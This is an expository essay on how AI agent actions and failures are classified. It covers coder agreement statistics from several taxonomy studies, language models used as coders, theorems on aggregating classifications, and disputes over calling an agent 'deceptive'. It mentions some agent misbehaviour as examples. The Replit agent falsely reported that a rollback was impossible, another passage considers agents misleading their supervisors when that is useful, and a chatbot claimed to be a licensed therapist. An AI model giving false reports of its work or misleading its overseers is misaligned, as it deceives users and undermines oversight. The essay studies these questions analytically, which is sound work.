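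The same thing happens with real data. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had two language models look for failures in 10,000 ChatGPT conversations. One category was "the drift", in which a conversation loses its connection to what the user originally wanted. The models agreed on it 94% of the time, but kappa was only 0.32. These figures imply that the models used the label for about 5% of conversations. For an even rarer feature, whether the AI asked for feedback, raw agreement rounded to 100% and kappa was 0.09.

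Researchers often use Fleiss' kappa when there are three or more coders. In this measure, observed agreement is the average share of coder pairs that agree on a case, and chance agreement depends on how often the whole group uses each label.

### Measured values

The sample behind Act-ONOMY's figures is very small. Gao and colleagues had two coders discuss 30 sentences from research papers to clarify the definitions, then label 20 new sentences separately. At Carnegie Mellon, the two researchers who had helped write the twelve failure modes coded 139 incidents.

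In other studies, the coders had less to do with writing the categories. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) sorted failures from research papers and the software site GitHub into 65 types. A second annotator, who had trained on separate cases, then recoded a sample without seeing the original labels. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) collected 536 failed attempts at web tasks by groups of cooperating agents, and three annotators checked each one for four symptoms. In *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026), a model had to decide whether to speak up in a group conversation. Two people read its reasoning and chose which of five reasons it gave for speaking, such as correcting a fact or supplying data, or marked that it gave no clear reason.

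| Study | What the coders labelled | Sample | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Actions | 20 sentences | 0.87 |
| Gao and colleagues | Sub-actions | 20 sentences | 0.72 |
| Wang and colleagues (Carnegie Mellon) | Twelve failure modes | 139 incidents | 0.74 to 0.93 |
| Li and colleagues (Birmingham) | Type of failure, GitHub | 150 failures | 0.65 |
| Li and colleagues (Birmingham) | Type of failure, papers | 80 failures | 0.72 |
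| Luan and colleagues | Four symptoms | 536 failed attempts | 0.374 to 0.718 (Fleiss) |
| Mendi and Bent | Reason for speaking | 120 pieces of reasoning | 0.21 |

The table is a poor guide to which taxonomy is best, because the coders had different material and different numbers of categories to choose from. The Act-ONOMY figures are also sensitive to a few disagreements. If chance agreement was about 20%, a kappa of 0.87 means that the coders disagreed on roughly two of the 20 sentences, and two more disagreements would have reduced it to 0.75. Act-ONOMY has 46 sub-actions, so if each sentence receives one label, 20 sentences leave most of them untested.

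Luan's annotators also had to find the step with the earliest correctable error in each attempt. All three chose the same step in 396 of the 536 attempts (73.9%), and at least two did in 95.9%. Kappa isn't defined here because the attempts don't share a list of steps to use as labels. Chance agreement should be low when there are many steps to choose from, which makes 73.9% more impressive than the 92% in the example with five violations. But all three annotators agreed on everything they had to record about an attempt, including its symptoms and the faulty step, for only 39.2% of attempts.

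### What the weak categories have in common

Of the four symptoms in Luan's study, "repeated or stalled progress" had the lowest kappa, 0.374, even though pairs of annotators agreed 79% of the time. The lowest in the Carnegie Mellon study was "accumulated behavioral drift", at 0.74. Both categories, like "the drift", describe a pattern across many steps, so a coder has to decide what to compare the later steps with and how much change or repetition is enough for the category to apply.

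Luan's codebook counts an action as repetition only if the agent does much the same thing again after it is clear from the trace that its plan cannot succeed. A first failed action, one justified retry or a retry with new information does not count. Two careful coders can easily disagree about when the failure became clear. "Unclear agent role", which had the highest kappa in the Carnegie Mellon study (0.93), is much easier to recognise because the evidence may be a single sentence, such as a chatbot's claim to be a licensed therapist.

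Coders also struggle to agree when they have to judge what an agent should have done. The models in Potts and Sudhof's study tagged smaller features of each conversation before looking for drift and other patterns. Kappa was 0.81 for whether the AI acknowledged a correction, compared with 0.21 for whether it produced an answer without asking for clarification and 0.10 for whether it delivered too much. But kappa was also only 0.26 for whether the AI referred to the user's own words, even though that ought to be visible in the text.

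The main difficulty in *Why2Speak* seems to be that the categories overlap. An assistant that tells a group it has the wrong deadline both corrects a fact and supplies data. In nine cases, one coder chose factual correction where the other chose data provision.

Rarity also lowers some of these figures, but it does not fully explain them. Luan's annotators used "repeated or stalled progress" in about a fifth of their judgements, so they would have agreed 67% of the time by chance. Their actual agreement was only 12 percentage points higher.

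Coders can disagree about a real category if it has no sharp boundary, though a conventionalist might take low agreement as a sign that the category is not real. People disagree about when dusk begins because the light fades gradually, and an agent's behaviour could change gradually too. In that case it would be better to measure the change, for example by counting how often the agent repeats a failed command, than to make coders answer yes or no.

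### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the extent to which repeated measurements give the same result, and validity is the extent to which they measure what they are supposed to. Kappa measures reliability, so it can support the claim that people who use the same codebook agree with each other. Researchers need separate evidence to show that people who started without the codebook would arrive at the same categories, or that the categories match something real.

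Two Western astrologers who know a hundred people's birthdays will agree on every star sign, so their kappa will be 1. Chinese astrologers, who use the year of birth, can agree just as well on a different set of signs. Neither group's agreement is evidence that people's signs are related to their character.

Training and discussion can produce agreement in much the same way. In the Birmingham team's pilot, kappa was only about 0.3 to 0.4. Li and colleagues then refined the codebook and its rules for borderline cases, and later checks of the failure types gave kappas of 0.65 and 0.72. The failures had not become more distinct. Better rules can raise kappa either by helping coders notice an existing difference or by setting an arbitrary boundary, like a rule about which side of the road to drive on, so the rise alone doesn't show which happened.

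Some taxonomies have a high kappa because their designers revise them until they do. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) describes AdaMAST, a system that generates a list of failure categories from an agent's traces. Four language models label traces with a draft list and discuss their differences. If their average kappa is below 0.75, the system merges, adds or relabels categories and tries again with new traces, for up to five rounds. Cemri's team states that passing this test shows only that the models can apply the list consistently, not that the categories are correct.

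Agreement can also hide mistakes. In Luan's study, a fourth annotator reviewed all the evidence and made the final decisions. This person removed 16 labels that the other three had all used to mark a broken task constraint, and added "repeated or stalled progress" to 86 attempts where none of the three had marked it. The fourth annotator could be wrong, and a single reviewer's reliability is unknown. But at least one side made many mistakes in these cases, even though the original three agreed completely.

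Low agreement between coders is more informative about their accuracy than high agreement. The two coders in Mendi and Bent's study agreed on 46 of 120 items. If each item has one correct label, at most one of them was right on each of the other 74. Even if both were right whenever they agreed, they gave at most 46 + 46 + 74 = 166 correct labels out of 240, so their average accuracy was at most 69%. If they had agreed on every item, their accuracy could have been anywhere from 0% to 100%.

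### Whether separate teams find the same categories

MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, is the best-known list of failures in groups of cooperating agents. Researchers led by Mert Cemri published it in 2025, with 14 categories drawn from hundreds of annotated traces. When the Birmingham team compared its own 65 failure types with MAST, 63% of its GitHub failures belonged to types that had no counterpart in MAST.

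Much of this gap comes from the range of failures each team studied, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that different teams classify failures differently. MAST covers how agents work together, while the largest type of failure on GitHub, at 26%, was an external tool or service that did not work. All 14 MAST categories correspond to at least one Birmingham type, and MAST makes finer distinctions about coordination between agents. The two taxonomies differ in what they cover, but they do not contradict each other.

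Comparing taxonomies also requires judgement. The Birmingham team checked its figure by inspecting 50 GitHub failures one by one, and judged that MAST could not describe 39 of them (78%). The comparison of types had implied 33 (66%). The two methods gave the same answer for only 36 of the 50 failures, a kappa of about 0.32. The 63% is therefore unreliable as an exact figure, although the gap was large by both methods.

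The source of the examples also matters. Planning failures made up 8.1% of the Birmingham team's examples from research papers but 0.7% of those from GitHub. Badly formatted input accounted for 65 of the GitHub failures and none of those from the papers, so a team that read only the papers would have had no examples on which to base that category.

AdaMAST's lists also vary with their material. Cemri's team generated lists for six subject areas and measured the overlap between each pair, dividing the number of categories in both lists by the number in at least one. The average was 0.14, which for two lists of 20 categories would mean about five in common. When the team grouped the categories into broad families, the overlap rose to 0.50. The researchers deny that there is a true taxonomy to be found, so they say that AdaMAST "induces" a taxonomy rather than "infers" one. Their results do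 not establish that there is no true taxonomy, because the failures of mathematics agents and programming agents could each have real divisions of their own, just as birds and metals need different classifications.

A more direct comparison used TRAIL, the benchmark whose annotators sometimes gave one step two labels. Cemri's team took 117 of its traces, which four experts had annotated, and had a panel of language models label them once with TRAIL's own categories and once with categories that AdaMAST had generated from the traces. The panel's agreement with the experts on broad areas of failure was 0.516 with TRAIL's categories and 0.682 with AdaMAST's. The models and their instructions were the same, so the difference came from the categories.

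The improvement is surprising because we would expect the experts' labels to be easiest to reproduce with the categories written for them. It suggests that TRAIL's definitions omit some distinctions its experts were making, or draw them badly. It also modestly supports the idea that people and machines can reach similar categories independently, since AdaMAST generated its list without human labels for the traces. But the agreement covers only broad areas, and the researchers had to decide which new categories matched which of TRAIL's.

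These teams were also not fully independent. The Birmingham researchers knew MAST when they wrote their paper, several MAST authors worked on AdaMAST, and Luan's team derived its four symptoms from MAST. If their lists had matched closely, these links to MAST could have explained it.

### Language models as coders

Language models can label far more traces than people can. They also make some new experiments possible because they can label the same trace with each codebook without remembering the others, which a person who has already learned one codebook can't do. The comparison on TRAIL depended on this.

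Models can agree without being accurate. When Potts and Sudhof's two models read the conversations, their kappa for whether a conversation had failed, and whether the user had noticed, was 0.62. Kappa was highest, at 0.84, when the models could not see the conversation and instead read a short report listing features that three models had already tagged. When they received both the report and the conversation, it was 0.77.

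The report may have helped by directing both models to relevant evidence. But if it left out an error, both models would miss it, and that would count as agreement. Potts and Sudhof chose the report because it produced the highest agreement, and argue that this suits a study of broad patterns. That is reasonable if the report's omissions are random, but if it regularly leaves out one kind of failure, the broad patterns will be wrong too.

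Models may also make the same mistakes because they were trained on much of the same text. Suppose two models each mislabel 20% of traces in a yes-or-no task. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 4% of traces, and they disagree on 32%, so the researcher can tell that some labels are wrong. If they mislabel the same traces, they agree on every trace even though 20% of the labels are wrong.

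Using models from different developers may reduce this problem. When Cemri's team replaced its mixed panel with four copies of GPT-5.4, agreement with the TRAIL experts fell from 0.682 to 0.625. Some of that drop could be because the other models were better at the task. Models from different companies also share much of their training text, which probably includes published lists of agent failures. If several models independently proposed MAST's categories, they might only be repeating their training text.

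People can agree with a model more than with each other. In Mendi and Bent's study, two people and GPT-5 labelled the same reasoning. The two people had a kappa of 0.21 with each other, but 0.42 and 0.53 with GPT-5. Exactly two of the three coders agreed on 68 items, and GPT-5 was one of the two on 63. Mendi and Bent blame the disagreement on unclear boundaries between the categories, and argue that no automatic coder can be more reliable than the scheme it applies.

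The figures also fit another explanation, in which GPT-5 was always right and each person either recognised the correct reason or guessed. The kappa between the two people would then be roughly the product of their kappas with GPT-5, 0.42 × 0.53 = 0.22, which is almost exactly what Mendi and Bent found. On this explanation, the categories were fine and the people were careless or poorly trained. But the kappas could be the same if the reasoning often gave several reasons at once and GPT-5 consistently picked the most prominent one, and the labels alone cannot show which explanation is right.

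The Birmingham team found a similar pattern on GitHub failures. Its main annotator agreed more with a language model (kappa 0.81) than with the second human annotator (0.65), though the samples differed. The team had also used a language model's suggestions as candidate labels, which could have influenced how the annotator sorted failures. Having a person check a model's labels tests them less well than having the person label the trace from scratch.

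### Testing categories by repairing failures

To show that categories match something real, researchers need evidence other than more labels. Luan's team used repairs as that evidence. Its software used fixed rules and a language model to look for steps that showed one of the four symptoms. It then replayed the recorded attempt up to a suspicious step, added advice suited to the symptom, and let the agents continue. For example, the advice for agents that were repeating themselves was to take an action that would make progress.

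| Method | Attempts repaired, out of 536 |
|---|---|
| Advice at a suspicious step | 108 (20.1%) |
| Starting again, up to three times | 37 (6.9%) |
| Intervening at a random step | 20 (3.7%) |
| Intervening at the last step | 7 (1.3%) |

A separate program checked whether each task had succeeded, so these results did not depend on coders agreeing. They suggest that the symptoms help locate something that affects whether an attempt fails. The results are weaker evidence for distinguishing the four symptoms, because the software might have succeeded by finding the right step, whatever advice it gave there. Researchers could test this by giving advice meant for a different symptom at the same step. If that worked just as well, the four categories would be no better than a single category for "something went wrong here".

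Cemri's team tested whole lists in a similar way. A programming agent attempted 50 tasks. It solved 25 without any prompt to check its work, 30 when it had to reflect in its own words, 34 when it checked its work against MAST, and 35 when it used a list generated from its own past failures. The one-task difference between the two lists comes from a single set of runs, so it means very little. A pluralist realist could say that both lists describe real failures. A conventionalist could reply that any sensible checklist makes an agent more careful. Giving the agent an equally long list of plausible failures that it never commits would help decide between these views.

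## What happens when separate classifications are combined by vote

A community needs a way to combine its members' judgements to settle what an agent's action counts as. In the study of failed web tasks, a fourth annotator made the final decision. Majority voting, which many people would think fairer, can give contradictory results when categories are linked, and it can leave a category empty even though every voter put something in it.

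### When majorities contradict each other

Suppose a codebook defines a violation as an action that is both unauthorised and harmful, and three coders judge the same action.

| | Unauthorised? | Harmful? | Violation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coder 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Coder 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose a violation is defined as an action that is both unauthorised and harmful. Even if each coder applies this definition correctly, one majority can find that an action was unauthorised, another that it was harmful, and a third that it was not a violation. Kornhauser and Sager first described this problem in courts with several judges, and Philip Pettit named it the discursive dilemma.

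List's *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* (2006) compares two standard solutions. The coders can vote on each of the two conditions and then apply the definition, which makes the action a violation. Or they can vote only on whether the action is a violation, in which case it isn't classified as one.

Voting on the conditions gives the group a reason for its verdict, so a developer knows what to fix and a user can dispute the finding on either condition. But the group may call an action a violation when most of its members think it wasn't. It can even overturn a unanimous verdict. Suppose another codebook says that an action is a violation if it breaks an instruction, exposes private data or misleads the user. Three coders all think that an agent committed a violation, but each for a different reason. Each condition then gets only one vote out of three, so the group clears the agent.

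Voting on the conditions can also reward dishonesty. In the table, coder 2 thinks there was no violation and can get that verdict by falsely voting that the action was authorised, which reverses the majority on that condition. If all the coders care only about the verdict and vote accordingly, voting on the conditions gives the same result as voting on the conclusion. Voting on the conclusion removes the incentive to lie, because nobody gains by misreporting a single yes or no, but it leaves the group without an agreed reason for its verdict.

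The methods also differ in accuracy. List considers people who are right 65% of the time about each of two conditions. If both conditions are true, such a person recognises both only 42% of the time (0.65 × 0.65). Three such coders, making their mistakes independently, would detect a real violation 52% of the time by voting on the conditions and 38% of the time by voting on the conclusion. As the group grows, the detection rate approaches 100% for voting on the conditions and zero for voting on the conclusion. But voting on the conditions produces more false alarms. If an action was harmful but authorised, the three coders would wrongly call it a violation 20% of the time by voting on the conditions and 13% of the time by voting on the conclusion.

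Sometimes the conclusion is easier to judge than the conditions. Experts may recognise that a space shuttle is unsafe but disagree about which part is faulty. If they vote on each part separately, they may approve every part and launch an unsafe shuttle. Similarly, coders who read a long trace could recognise that the agent broke some rule but disagree about which one. They would then do better to vote on whether it broke any rule.

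This comparison assumes that each question has a right answer. Whether data disappeared is a matter of fact, and whether anyone gave permission usually is too. A conventionalist could say that "violation" means whatever the community decides, but the community would then also have to choose a method for combining judgements, because the same judgements in the table make the action a violation by one method and not by the other.

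If every combination of judgements were equally likely, the two methods would disagree about a quarter of the time in a large group. Each coder would accept each condition half the time and both conditions a quarter of the time. Both conditions would therefore win majorities in about a quarter of cases, but the conclusion almost never would. A different way of averaging over the possibilities gives 12.5%. Neither figure comes from real coders, who don't judge at random because they read the same trace.

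Taxonomies with several levels have a similar problem. Suppose two of five coders label an action "wrong target" and the other three each choose a different kind of deception. "Wrong target" gets the most votes, although most coders think the agent deceived someone.

A better voting rule would not remove the difficulty, as List and Pettit proved in *Aggregating sets of judgments* (2002). When at least three people judge linked questions like these, including the link itself, no procedure can do all of the following: accept every combination of consistent judgements, count all voters equally, apply the same rule to every question, answer every question and produce consistent answers. A group that votes on the conditions does not apply the same rule to every question, because it derives its conclusion instead of voting on it.

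A group could instead leave some questions open, for example by accepting a statement only if more than two thirds of the coders accept it. It could then never accept both conditions and deny the conclusion. If it did, fewer than a third of the coders would disagree with each of these three positions, so at least one coder would have to hold all three, which no consistent coder does. But with three coders, this rule requires all of them to agree, so they would decide nothing about the action in the table.

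### Maniquet and Mongin's theorem

Coders often choose one category from a list instead of answering yes-or-no questions. Maniquet and Mongin (2016), in *A theorem on aggregating classifications*, proved that combining these choices has a difficulty of its own. Suppose there are at least three categories and at least as many actions as categories, and that each coder puts every action in exactly one category. The theorem is about rules that meet four conditions:

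- No category is empty. Every coder uses each category at least once, and the combined classification must do so too.
- The rule gives a result for every combination of classifications that the coders could submit.
- The rule respects unanimity. If all the coders put an action in the same category, the combined classification puts it there.
- The rule treats each action separately. Where it puts an action depends only on where the coders put that action, whatever they think of the others. Maniquet and Mongin call this independence.

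Any rule that meets all four conditions is a dictatorship, meaning that one particular coder's classification always becomes the group's, whatever the others submit.

Majority voting is not a dictatorship, so it must break one of the conditions. Suppose three coders sort four actions into A (errors), B (breaches of instructions) and C (deceptions).

| | w | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder 1 | C | A | B | B |
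| Coder 2 | A | C | B | B |
| Coder 3 | A | A | C | B |
| Majority | A | A | B | B |

Every coder uses all three categories and thinks the agent deceived someone exactly once. But each coder labels a different action as the deception, so the majority result contains no deceptions. This example illustrates the difficulty by showing that one rule fails for one set of classifications, but a proof of the theorem has to cover every possible rule.

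Maniquet and Mongin first prove that the group can put an action in a category only if at least one coder did. Suppose there are three categories, A, B and C, and that some coders put x in A, the others put it in B, and the rule puts it in C. By independence, x must stay in C however the coders classify the other actions. Now suppose those who put x in A put y in B, those who put x in B put y in A, and everyone puts all the remaining actions in C. Each coder still uses all three categories. By unanimity, the remaining actions go in C, where x already is. That leaves only y, which cannot fill both A and B.

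Suppose that one group of coders puts x in A, everyone else puts it in B, and the rule puts it in A. Suppose also that the group puts y in B, everyone else puts y in C, and no one puts any action besides x and y in B. The rule must put at least one action in B. It can't be x, which is in A, or an action that no one put in B, so it must be y, as the group chose. With more arguments of this sort, Maniquet and Mongin prove that such a group is "decisive", meaning that whenever its members agree on how to classify an action, the rule classifies it the same way.

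They also prove that whenever the coders are divided into two camps, one camp is decisive, and that if two groups are decisive, so are the coders who belong to both. All the coders together are decisive, by unanimity. If the smallest decisive group had several members, we could split it into two parts. Either the first part or everyone outside it would be decisive. In the second case, the second part would be decisive, because its members are the coders who belong to both the original group and the group outside the first part. Either way, a group smaller than the smallest decisive group would be decisive, which is a contradiction. The smallest decisive group therefore has one member, who is the dictator.

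### Weakening the conditions

Giving up unanimity does not help much. Cailloux, Hervouin and colleagues (2023), in *Classification aggregation without unanimity*, require only that each action could end up in any category if the coders submitted suitable classifications. When there are more actions than categories, the rule must still copy one coder, though it may swap the labels, for example by turning all of that coder's As into Bs and Bs into As. This result also covers two categories. With only two actions and two categories, there are fairer rules, such as a majority vote among three coders, which works because anyone who puts one action in A has to put the other in B.

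Filmus (2026), in *Classification aggregation*, asks whether it would help to let a rule very occasionally leave a category empty. Filmus assumes that the coders choose their classifications independently and at random. If the chance of an empty category is low enough, the rule must either almost always copy one coder, apart from swapped labels, or put at least one action in the same category almost regardless of the votes. How low the chance must be depends on the number of actions and categories, but not on the number of coders.

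Filmus also describes every rule that treats actions separately and never leaves a category empty. Each of these rules either copies one coder or assigns at least one action to each category in advance. A codebook with a standard example of each category works in much the same way. If nobody can vote to move the standard examples, coders can vote freely on new cases without leaving any category empty.

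Another idea is to limit the classifications coders may submit. Craven (2023), in *Domain Restrictions in the Aggregation of Classifications*, finds very little scope for this in Maniquet and Mongin's framework. In a related framework, which adds conditions about pairs of objects, a majority-based rule works only if each object is eligible for at most two categories. That limit alone would not keep every category filled in Maniquet and Mongin's framework. In the example with four actions, C was empty even though no action received more than two different labels.

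Giving up independence allows many more rules, but it can still be impossible to treat all coders and all actions equally. In *Anonymous and neutral classification aggregation*, Cailloux, Hervouin and colleagues prove that with three coders, four actions and three categories, no rule that treats all coders alike and all actions alike can fill every category. Suppose the three coders label one action A, B and C respectively, a second B, C and A, and a third C, A and B. Each of these actions gets one vote for each category, so such a rule must put all three in the same category. The fourth action can fill only one of the other two categories, so at least one stays empty.

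The combined classification could also give an action several labels, as Fioravanti, Kurata and Stamatis (2026) allow in *Classification Aggregation with Multiple Memberships*. The simplest rule accepts every label that any coder proposes. In the example, w and x would each be both an error and a deception, y would be both a breach and a deception, and no category would be empty. But then one careless coder could add a false accusation to any action. If each label needed support from two coders, C would be empty again.

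Finally, an action can belong to a category to a degree. *Fuzzy Classification Aggregation* (Fioravanti, 2024) proves that under suitable conditions the acceptable rules are weighted averages of the individual classifications. If the three coders have equal weight, w, x and y each belong to C to degree one third. These degrees add up to one, which matches the one deception each coder found. For measuring how often agents deceive, the average is therefore better than the majority result, which is zero. It is less useful for deciding whether w was a deception, because "one third deceptive" describes disagreement among the coders, not a feature of the action.

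### Whether the theorem applies to action taxonomies

Most action taxonomies can have empty categories. If an agent deceived nobody in four actions, the "deception" category should be empty, and a rule that had to fill it would record a deception that never happened. If categories can be left empty, the theorem does not rule out plurality voting, in which each action goes in the category with the most votes and ties go to whichever category comes first on a fixed list. This rule respects unanimity, treats each action separately and has no dictator. But if three coders choose three different categories, the order of the list determines the result, so putting the most serious categories first would make the agent look worse.

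Even when an empty category would be a mistake, it may be unlikely. Maniquet and Mongin give the example of astronomers who sort distant objects into stars, exoplanets, brown dwarfs and others. A large enough sample will contain some of each. The same is probably true of a large collection of agent incidents. The theorem applies only to rules that fill every category for every possible combination of votes, and people who classify hundreds of incidents rarely need that guarantee.

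The condition is more realistic when people have to do something with every category. Supervisors who assign workers to tasks may have to staff every task. Fioravanti and colleagues mention a French scheme that set aside separate budgets for energy, the circular economy and biodiversity. If the organisers can't move money between budgets, the money for a category without projects goes unspent. The same would apply to a developer that reserved money to repair at least one failure of each type. A team choosing examples for a codebook would also need something in every category, since a category without an example is hard to teach.

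The discursive dilemma is therefore the greater threat to action taxonomies. It requires only that categories have several conditions, as "violation" and "unauthorised access" do, not that every category has a member.

### What deliberation can do that voting cannot

Unlike a vote, discussion can change the coders' judgements. Coder 3 might have missed the message that forbade the action. If coder 2 points it out and coder 3 accepts that the action was unauthorised, the majority accepts both conditions and the conclusion, so the contradiction disappears. Coders may also discover that they mean different things by "harmful", in which case they need a clearer definition before they vote again.

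Discussion can help make the majority's answers consistent even if it doesn't produce agreement. Suppose the coders can stand in a line so that, on every question, all those who answer yes are on one side and all those who answer no are on the other. If their number is odd, the coder in the middle agrees with the majority on every question, so the majority's answers are as consistent as that coder's. The three coders who disagreed about the violation can't form such a line. List cites some evidence that discussion can bring about such an order in people's preferences, but it doesn't always do so. A group that still disagrees also has to choose a voting method.

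People may also be less willing to misreport their views when they have to defend them to colleagues. But coders who talk to each other can adopt each other's mistakes, and the accuracy of a large group's vote depends on its members making mistakes independently. If coders record their judgements and reasons separately before the discussion, they can still learn from it, and others can check whether they changed their minds because of evidence in the trace or because a senior colleague disagreed.

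## How categories are challenged and revised

If coders label a company's agent deceptive, the company might argue that they misread the trace, that nobody can tell where deception begins, or that the label doesn't help predict what the agent will do next. It might also complain that the definition favours its competitors, or that the people who wrote it had no right to judge anyone's product. An answer to one of these objections may not address the others.

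### Five challenges

The trace is the best evidence on whether coders misapplied a category. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 attempts at tasks on websites and desktop software that five benchmarks had marked as failures, and concluded that 23 of these verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 cases the agent had done the task, and in seven the task was broken. One broken task, for example, concerned the battery level of a simulated computer that had no battery. These errors are a reason to apply the category "failure" more carefully, not to abandon it. The trace has to be complete, though. When the team removed the screenshots, its two language-model judges found 8 and 6 of the successes that the benchmarks had missed, down from 14 and 10.

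The right response to a complaint about an unclear boundary is a better rule. Gao and colleagues report that two coders using a draft of the Act-ONOMY codebook on 15 sentences reached kappas of only 0.53 for actions and 0.48 for sub-actions. The two then spent about an hour and a half discussing definitions and wrote explicit boundary rules. In a later test, their kappas were 0.87 and 0.72. They had also had more practice by then, but the rules probably helped.

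If critics say that a category predicts nothing, its defenders have to show that it predicts something in cases they did not use to define it. "Deceptive" would pass this test if agents that made one deceptive report before release were more likely than other agents to mislead users afterwards.

A category can also serve some people at others' expense, even when coders apply it perfectly. Brigandt discusses oppositional defiant disorder, a diagnosis that psychiatrists give mainly to young people. Nancy Potter argues that the category is biased against Black boys in the United States, whose defiance at school can be a rational response to racism. Potter objects to the definition itself, so more careful diagnosis would not solve the problem. An action taxonomy could have the same fault. If "violation" covered only breaches of the user's instructions, an agent that followed instructions to send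 spam to thousands of strangers would commit no violation. Evidence about who is harmed under each possible definition would help settle such complaints.

People who ask Suchman's question about who defines the categories may not be asking for evidence about agents. A taxonomy's developers could answer them by showing that a recognised body appointed the developers, that they consulted the people affected, or that those people can appeal.

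How much force each challenge has depends on the sort of category.

| Challenge | Natural kind | Convention | Value judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coders misapplied it | Strong: the facts can reveal an error | Strong: the agreed rule can reveal an error | Weaker: people may agree on the facts but not on the standard |
| Its boundary is unclear | Weak: real kinds can shade into each other | Strong, but a new rule can fix it | Moderate: a precise rule may miss what people care about |
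| It predicts nothing | Close to fatal | Weak, unless its purpose is prediction | Weak: wrongful acts need not have much else in common |
| It serves some at others' expense | Weak against the category, strong against some uses of it | Strong: people could have drawn the line elsewhere | Strong: the values are what is in dispute |
| Its authors had no standing | Weak: anyone can discover a real division | Strong: its authority comes from agreement | Stronger if values depend on a community than if there are moral facts to discover |

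Many categories combine a physical event with a rule. "Unauthorised deletion", for example, depends on a rule about permission, so a company could accept that its agent deleted the data but deny that whoever forbade the deletion had the authority to do so.

### Arguing over the word "deceived"

Suppose a user and an engineer agree on every recorded fact about an agent like Replit's. The agent said that a rollback was impossible, which was false, and the user believed it. Nothing in the trace shows whether the agent knew the claim was false. The user says the agent deceived them, and the engineer says it did not. It seems that one of them must have said something false.

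The philosophers Plunkett and Sundell (2013) explain how two people can both speak truly and still disagree. In one of their examples, Oscar and Callie are making chili for a party. They agree on how hot it tastes, but Oscar calls it spicy and Callie says it isn't spicy at all. If they have different thresholds in mind, both statements are true. But they still disagree about whether they should use "spicy" in a way that covers this chili. The choice matters because cooks tend to stop adding spice once they have agreed that a dish is spicy.

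Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation, meaning a dispute in which people use a word to argue about how it should be used. It differs from a dispute about how people already use the word. If a visitor asks what counts as tall in your country and you answer by pointing out a tall person, you are reporting a local standard, and you could be wrong about it. Metalinguistic negotiations can also involve words that lack a sliding scale like that of "spicy" or "tall". For example, people who know everything about the racehorse Secretariat's speed and victories can still argue over whether he was an athlete.

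This account weakens Horgan and Timmons's objection to Boyd's moral realism, because the two communities in their thought experiment could mean different things by "wrong" and still disagree about which meaning to adopt.

The user and the engineer may mean different things by "deceptive." The user might call an agent deceptive whenever it misleads someone with a claim it has not checked, while the engineer might require an intention to mislead. Both would then be right by their own definitions. The argument is still worth having if the label determines whether a safety team investigates or the company warns other customers.

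People may also disagree about whether they are arguing over words or facts. Rudolph (2023), in *Contested Metalinguistic Negotiation*, gives the example of the dispute over the New York Times Magazine's 1619 Project, which named the protection of slavery as a primary motive for American independence. A group of historians called this a factual error, and the project's defenders called it a matter of interpretation. Rudolph argues that if both sides agree about what individual colonists wanted, they are at least partly disputing how many colonists must share a motive before it counts as the colonists' motive.

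Someone can be right that a dispute is about how to use a word and still use that word badly. Rudolph imagines a speaker who knows the law but will call only landowners "eligible voters". Citing the law does not refute this speaker, but other people have good reason to reject the usage.

The user and the engineer can find out what kind of dispute they have. If it ends once each has explained what they mean, it was a misunderstanding. If they both meant to follow the company's codebook, they can look up the definition. If the engineer would change their mind after learning that the agent had just seen a working backup, a missing fact is part of the problem. If nothing like this would help, they are negotiating.

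However, negotiation may not be enough to resolve a dispute about values. Marques argues in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that such negotiation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. Since "deceived" is a thick term, the user may be complaining of bad treatment as well as describing what happened. Someone who thinks the company treated them badly will still think so even if everyone agrees to call the incident a "false report".

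### Choosing a definition by its purpose

The philosopher Sally Haslanger proposes choosing between definitions by asking what we want the concept for and which definition would serve that purpose best, rather than what people ordinarily mean by the word. In the best-known application, Haslanger defines women partly by the social subordination they face because others perceive them as female. This definition is meant to help people identify and fight injustice.

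The user wants to know when to rely on an agent's reports. For this purpose, it would make sense to say that an agent deceives someone if it confidently tells them something false without good grounds and they reasonably believe it. The Replit agent's claim about the rollback would probably qualify. The engineer may want to identify models that will mislead their supervisors whenever that is useful. A definition for that purpose has to mention causes, for example by requiring that the agent would have told the truth if the truth had served its task better. The public record of the Replit incident does not show whether the agent would have done so.

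Once the user and the engineer have stated their purposes, they may find that they need two categories. They would then only have to decide which one to call "deception", but that choice still matters because the word implies blame.

Even a single category can serve conflicting purposes. Brigandt points out that a broad definition of a mental disorder gives more people a right to treatment, while a narrow one protects more people from stigma. Similarly, if deception were defined broadly, more users would be warned about unreliable agents, but more developers would face accusations when their agents had only made mistakes.

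One objection is that a definition chosen for a purpose can hide facts. Suppose a company that wants to reassure its customers counts a false statement as deception only if the trace contains a written plan to mislead. It will report almost no deception, although its agents mislead as many people as before. Critics have similarly objected that, under Haslanger's definition of "woman", a woman whom nobody subordinates is not a woman, which makes her situation harder to describe. Khalidi holds more generally that scientific categories will not correspond to natural kinds if practical or political interests influence them.

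Brigandt replies that the legitimacy of the interests is what matters. Drug companies' interest in a wide definition of depression was not legitimate, so critics can object to the definition. Brigandt adds that people usually need accurate categories to achieve a practical aim. For example, doctors cannot improve anyone's health with a classification that ignores the causes of disease.

This reply works well for the user, because a definition that ignored how agents mislead people would not protect anybody, but it works less well for the company, which can reassure its customers with a low number whether or not it reflects anything real. Keeping the facts separate from the label is a partial safeguard. If coders record what the agent said, whether it was true, what evidence the agent had and who believed it, anyone can later apply a different definition and see what the first one left out.

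### From a proposal to a new version

When someone finds a behaviour that no category in Act-ONOMY fits, a software tool suggests a new category and a place for it. The person can add it to their own copy of the codebook at once. If they think others would find it useful, they can submit it to the project's public GitHub repository. Gao and colleagues review the proposal and include it in the next version if they accept it.

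They expect most new categories to be at the lowest level of the taxonomy, and the ten actions and most sub-actions to stay as they are. They also warn that a widely used vocabulary can limit how researchers describe behaviour that does not fit it, which is one reason they keep the codebook open to revision. But if many teams add categories to their own copies and never submit them, their results will become hard to compare.

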